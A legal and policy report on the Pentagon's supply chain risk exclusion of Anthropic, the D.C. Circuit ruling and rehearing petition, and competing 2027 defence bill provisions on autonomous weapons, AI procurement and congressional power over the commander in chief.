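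The remaining limits also depend largely on the official they are supposed to restrain. The Secretary decides which contract terms are essential, whether the matter is urgent and whether milder measures would be too burdensome, and the majority deferred to Hegseth on most of this. CCIA argues that the ruling turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. The Department has used that tool only once, but a vendor negotiating with the Department has to plan for what the law permits.

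### What contractors may do with Claude

The exclusion bars the Department from contracting with Anthropic and contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the Department's work. Lin set aside Hegseth's order that military suppliers cut all commercial ties with the company, and the exclusion does not revive it. After the April order, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was excluded from the Department's contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

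| What a defence contractor might do | Position after the September ruling |
|---|---|
| Hire Anthropic as a subcontractor on the Department's work | Barred |
| Deliver a system to the Department with Claude built into it | Barred |
| Use Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for the Department | Unclear |
| Use Claude in work for another federal agency | Allowed, unless that agency excludes Anthropic itself |
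| Use Claude for commercial customers or its own administration | Allowed |

The hardest case is a programmer who uses Claude to write code for a military system. Government lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation did not forbid this, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They added that the Department could still forbid it in other ways. Their assurance did not cover § 4713. Katsas approved a clean break without an inquiry into "every possible use of Claude", which suggests that the later ruling may reach further. A cautious contractor would ask its contracting officer for a written answer.

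Many may prefer not to ask. Lawyers at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company with a large defence contract and a small commercial use for Claude might well decide the risk is not worth it. Anthropic could then lose some of the business it would have lost under the boycott, although no valid order requires anyone to drop the company.

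### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to rehear the case or, failing that, for all the court's active judges to do so ("en banc"). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's warning that the ruling puts American businesses at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

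Under the federal rules, the full court may rehear a case that raises a question of exceptional importance or conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court or the appeals courts. Anthropic claims both grounds and also cites the conflict with Lin's judgment. That conflict is its weakest ground, because Lin was interpreting a different statute and her decision does not bind an appeals court. Exceptional importance is much easier to show, because every challenge to a § 4713 exclusion must go to the D.C. Circuit and no other appeals court can develop a competing interpretation.

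A rehearing looks more likely than usual. A majority of the active judges must vote for one, and the court seldom grants more than one or two a year. But Morse found in November that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, and concluded that the full court would probably take this one. In 2020 the court also overturned a panel decision, written by Rao, that had ordered a judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, President Trump's former national security adviser. Three cases are a small sample, and judges who dislike the majority's definition might still hesitate to overrule the Department on national security. Henderson's dissent would let them do so without questioning anyone's military judgment, because she relied only on what the statute means.

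If the court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment while it considers the matter, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges separately suspended it. If the court refuses a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. No D.C. Circuit ruling on the petition was publicly known by early December. Until the court rules, Katsas's definition applies to every federal agency that wants to exclude a supplier under § 4713.

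## Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Congress could decide by statute whether the military may use AI to choose targets or to analyse Americans' data. It could also narrow the definition of supply chain risk that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic. Congress usually makes such changes through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets defence policy and authorises military spending. In June 2026 a Senate committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its version of the 2027 act. By 9 December Congress had not passed the act, and the House and Senate had introduced competing texts.

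### The case for a statute over a contract

Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* describes the vendors' agreements as an attempt to govern military AI through procurement. She thinks procurement is poorly suited to the job. A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and they can change the terms whenever they both agree. They negotiate in private, so the public often cannot check the usage limits.

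A statute would apply to every model the military uses, including any the government builds itself and open models no vendor controls, so the Department could not avoid it by changing suppliers. It would also answer Hegseth's objection to "unelected tech executives", because elected lawmakers would have set the limit.

Legislation would also change what vendors' existing contracts allow. If Congress banned the military from searching purchased location data for patterns in Americans' movements, an any-lawful-use clause would no longer permit such searches. This would apply to xAI, which accepted such a clause without any published limits, and to OpenAI, which negotiated its own limits.

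The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urges Congress to use the 2027 defence bill to set such guardrails, so that the Department protects safety and meets its legal obligations as it develops AI.

The opposing view is that commanders need freedom to adapt. Congress passes one defence act a year, while AI models improve within months, so a technical rule could be obsolete before it took effect. Enemies would not be bound by it. A ship facing dozens of incoming missiles could be sunk if the law required a sailor to approve each shot. Hegseth's January memorandum reflects this view.

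This is a good argument against detailed rules on how a weapon must work in combat. It is much weaker against limits on domestic surveillance, where waiting a few days for a warrant seldom leads to deaths. It also depends on the Department writing adequate rules for itself, although the Secretary can relax most of them without a vote.

A vendor might still object to something a statute allowed, but it would find it harder to argue that it was filling a gap in the law.

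### What the Senate committee approved

Congress had already asked the Department to study and report on military AI. The defence act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI. One set up a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI, and another required the Department to create a standard way to assess the models it uses. Lawfare noted that section 1061 gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Department's legal analysis. These measures give lawmakers more information about the Department's use of AI but leave it to set its own limits on that use.

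The Senate's armed services committee went further in June 2026. It approved a draft that would put much of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the Department design weapons so that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also lists what this means in practice:

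- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end its attack.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets.
- It must comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement, treaties and the Department's own policy.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision on human authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Most of the committee's language came from a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted that language into the committee's basic text. The Arms Control Association attributed the senators' interest to unease about changes in the Department's AI policy, citing Hegseth's January order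 and the action against Anthropic.

The draft would not ban the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. A weapon could still pick its own targets if it passed the reviews and its operators could supervise and stop it. Under those conditions, the Senate's rules would allow the drone that the commander in the opening example wanted. The committee also urged the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

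Even so, if Congress put the directive's requirements into law, Hegseth would need new legislation to remove them, whereas he can now rewrite the directive himself. He would keep some freedom, because the Department would still decide in most cases how much human judgment is "appropriate". To make the reviews compulsory, Congress would also have to drop the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

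The draft also depends on testing, which it would assign to the Department's office of operational testing. But the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and after such a cut the office might approve weapons slowly or check them poorly.

The committee's clearest prohibition would bar AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Congress had adopted a weaker statement of policy in an earlier defence act, that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying out a President's nuclear orders. The draft would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets, a use Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban.

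The committee's draft was less specific about surveillance than other Democratic proposals. Its firmer rules were about weapons, on which the Department already had a detailed directive.

### Buying AI and excluding suppliers

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the act, also covers how the Department buys AI. Section 1637 is about competition in AI procurement, and section 1646 would bring alternative models onto the Department's generative AI platform. An officer who can switch models has less reason to demand that every vendor allow every lawful use, so these measures could address the Department's complaint about depending on Claude without overriding any vendor's usage limits.

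Section 1654 would set "biosecurity procurement requirements" for certain models. If that means vendors must prevent their models from helping people make biological weapons, Congress would be requiring the kind of safeguard that the D.C. Circuit cited as evidence of Anthropic's control over Claude. A vendor would then need to know which refusals the government wanted and which could get it excluded.

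Section 812 concerns information about supply chain risks, and section 831 would create a "Supply Chain Risk Management Integration Cell". Judging by their headings, these sections would improve coordination but would not narrow the definition of risk. Congress could reverse the D.C. Circuit's reading by adding one sentence to 41 U.S.C. § 4713 stating that a supplier does not create a supply chain risk merely by openly limiting the use of its product. The Department could still refuse to buy from that supplier, but not under this statute.

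Congress has been more direct about suppliers linked to China. Section 1532 of the 2026 act required the Department to keep AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek off its systems, and section 1651 of the Senate bill would revise the rules on prohibited AI. When Congress names a company or describes the foreign ties that worry it, a Secretary will find it harder to apply the ban to an American company he has quarrelled with.

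### What the House passed

The House took a lighter approach to autonomous weapons by calling for a policy update, which leaves most of the choices to the officials who write the policy. An early draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents (section 1501), a framework for deploying new models rapidly (section 1512) and an update of the policy on autonomous systems (section 1513). Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also describes the House version as requiring updates to the Department's policy.

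On procurement, the House was more helpful to vendors. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which regulatory clauses apply when the Department buys commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). That could make it harder for the Department to impose a standard any-lawful-use clause on every commercial AI contract, though it could still negotiate for the same term.

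Field also found that both chambers wanted to give the government broader default rights so that it could repair its own equipment. The Senate version did not explain how those rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. A right to repair a radar is different from a right to use an AI model for any purpose, but vendors would want Congress to say so clearly.

| Provision | What it would limit | How much freedom the Secretary would keep |
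|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and responsibility (Senate, including section 1653) | Military use of autonomous weapons and AI | Considerable, because the Department interprets "appropriate" |
| Reviews and testing of weapons (Senate) | Military use | Depends on whether Congress keeps the directive's waiver |
| AI and nuclear launch (Senate) | Military use | Very little, since the ban is categorical |
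| Competition and alternative models (Senate, sections 1637 and 1646) | How the Department buys AI | Choice of models, within any competition rules |
| Supply chain risk (Senate, sections 812 and 831) | Mainly how officials share and coordinate information | Probably the same power to exclude a vendor |
| Update of autonomy policy (House draft, section 1513) | Military use, through the Department's own policy | Nearly all of it |
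| Clauses in commercial purchases (House, section 803) | Terms the Department can impose on vendors | Freedom to negotiate terms individually |

### Two competing texts in December

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but the full Senate did not pass it. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records a 50–46 vote on 14 July to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

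Leaders of the two armed services committees then tried to negotiate a single text, but the talks broke down on 8 December. Roger Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, and Reed, its senior Democrat, released what they called negotiated language (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The House introduced a different bill within hours. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes a Politico report that called this unprecedented and said it was unclear how the chambers would reconcile the two bills. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) notes that neither version would rename the Department of Defense, although Republicans in both chambers had earlier voted to do so.

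The House text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In its titles on procurement and research, four sections mention AI or autonomy in their headings:

- Section 113 would set standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.
- Section 226 covers how autonomously unmanned surface vessels must operate.
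- Section 234 would test automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems.
- Section 241 requires a plan and report on military units built around drones.

These four sections cover acquiring autonomous systems and making them work securely. None appears to limit what a vendor may write into its contract or to change the Secretary's power to exclude a vendor.

The Senate committee's June rules on human judgment will become law only if both chambers pass them and the President signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto. Congress usually passes a defence act every year, so the collapse may be temporary. But negotiators under pressure to finish often drop provisions that only one chamber supports, and the House had not adopted the committee's detailed rules.

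### Standalone bills and the power of the purse

Several senators introduced separate bills after the dispute with Anthropic. Besides Gillibrand's proposal on nuclear weapons and the Reed–Coons bill, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin offered their own, and Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee borrowed substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill.

One bill, S. 4682, would require the Secretary to ensure that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when supervision is appropriate to the weapon's design, according to the text on govinfo. This wording weakens the rule, because the Secretary could decide that supervision was impracticable and would not need a waiver.

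Another bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656), deals partly with the security of AI models. The definitions in its govinfo text cover foreign adversaries' attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI systems, including through compromised staff, and attacks on the supply chain used to build them. These threats are much closer to the hidden interference Judge Henderson had in mind than to a vendor's published usage policy.

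Congress can also restrict the military through the separate appropriations bill, which provides the money. A typical restriction bars officials from spending any of the funds on a certain activity. The Senate bill, for example, would extend a ban on using money to transfer prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Congress could forbid spending on a particular use of AI in the same way, and the limit would last as long as Congress kept renewing it.

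The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion and lists munitions, drones, missile defence and shipbuilding among its priorities for extra money. The accompanying draft bill dates from November. Congress had until 11 December to keep the government funded.

Lawmakers can also use money to pressure individual officials. Two sections of the Senate bill would restrict travel funds for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post held by Emil Michael. According to Field, the bill often restricts travel funds until officials meet an objective. This penalty is mild, but it doesn't raise the question of whether Congress is trying to direct a battle.

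### Whether Congress can bind the commander in chief

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring that operators always be able to stop an autonomous weapon. During a war, the enemy jams the radio link to one of these weapons, so no operator can stop it. The President orders the navy to use it anyway, arguing that Congress cannot tell a commander how to fight.

The argument for a core presidential power starts with unity of command, because one person must be able to respond to an enemy more quickly than hundreds of lawmakers could. Chief Justice Chase accepted in *Ex parte Milligan* that Congress may not direct campaigns, and choosing a weapon during an attack is part of a campaign. In 2002 the Justice Department took this reasoning much further, arguing that Congress could no more restrict the interrogation of enemy prisoners than dictate battlefield tactics. The Department withdrew that opinion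 in 2004, after it became public.

Defenders of presidential power can also cite *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel listed as their birthplace in their passports, but the President refused to carry it out. The Supreme Court sided with the President because he alone decides which governments and territorial claims the United States recognises. The case proves that some presidential powers can override a statute, but it does not show that the choice of weapons is one of them, because the Constitution gives Congress power to regulate the armed forces and no comparable power over recognition.

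The best early authority on the other side is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During an undeclared naval war with France, Captain George Little followed President John Adams's orders and seized the *Flying Fish*, which was coming from a French port and turned out to be Danish. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to excuse an officer who obeyed his superiors, but the Court held Little personally liable for damages. The President's order could not make lawful a seizure that went beyond what Congress had allowed.

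*Little* has limits as a precedent for AI weapons. Congress was enforcing a ban on trade, and the ship was not attacking anyone, so a President could call it a case about commerce and property, not combat. But Adams had given a military order during hostilities, and the Court still treated Congress's choice as binding.

The legal scholars David Barron and Martin Lederman examined the wider history in a two-part article, *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008). The title refers to Jackson's description of a President who defies Congress. They found that Congress had regulated how the country fights since the founding, and that for most of that time Presidents did not claim a general right to disregard such laws. Such claims became common only after the Korean War began. Barron and Lederman accepted one firm limit on Congress, which is that it may not give command to someone the President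 does not control.

The Supreme Court came close to their position in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). President George W. Bush had created military commissions to try prisoners at Guantánamo, and the Court found that the commissions broke rules Congress had made. It added that, whatever power the President might have without a statute, he "may not disregard limitations" that Congress had properly placed on him.

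Congress has also restricted particular means of fighting. It has made the use of chemical and biological weapons a crime, with narrow exceptions, and in 2005 it banned cruel treatment of prisoners. In 1996 it ordered a one-year moratorium on most uses of anti-personnel landmines, to begin three years later. Military leaders objected, partly out of concern for the defence of South Korea, and Congress backed down in 1998, before the moratorium started. Lawmakers listened to commanders, but their retreat does not show that they lacked the power to pass the ban.

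Congress therefore has a stronger case when it makes a general rule in advance. Testing requirements, a ban on a class of weapon and a duty to keep an operator in control all resemble rules for governing the forces. The proposed ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is especially easy to defend because it keeps the decision with the President and the people under his command. A President would have a better constitutional objection if Congress told the navy which weapon to fire in a particular battle, or if a rule left a ship unable to defend itself. Congress could avoid the second problem by including an exception for sudden attacks, like the one Directive 3000.09 already has for some defensive weapons.

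Limits on domestic surveillance are further from battlefield command, but a President might still resist them. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without the approval FISA required. The Justice Department defended this partly by arguing that FISA could not override the commander in chief. A district court ruled the programme illegal in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications. The Supreme Court never decided whether Bush had the power he claimed.

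The same difficulty would arise with a secret AI programme. The owner of the *Flying Fish* knew who had taken his ship and could sue the captain, but an American whose location data an AI model had searched would probably never find out about the search. Someone injured by an autonomous weapon abroad would also struggle to get an American court to hear a claim.

Congress can try to enforce the limits it sets, with mixed results. In 2014 the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department had broken the law by paying for the transfer. The administration replied that waiting would have endangered Bergdahl's life. The exchange was not reversed, and nobody was prosecuted.

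The Senate committee's requirements for an incident database and records of target selection would make violations easier to find. Lawmakers could then question officials or cut a programme's funding without waiting for an injured person to sue. But they would need access to the records, most of which would be classified, and enough votes to act on them.
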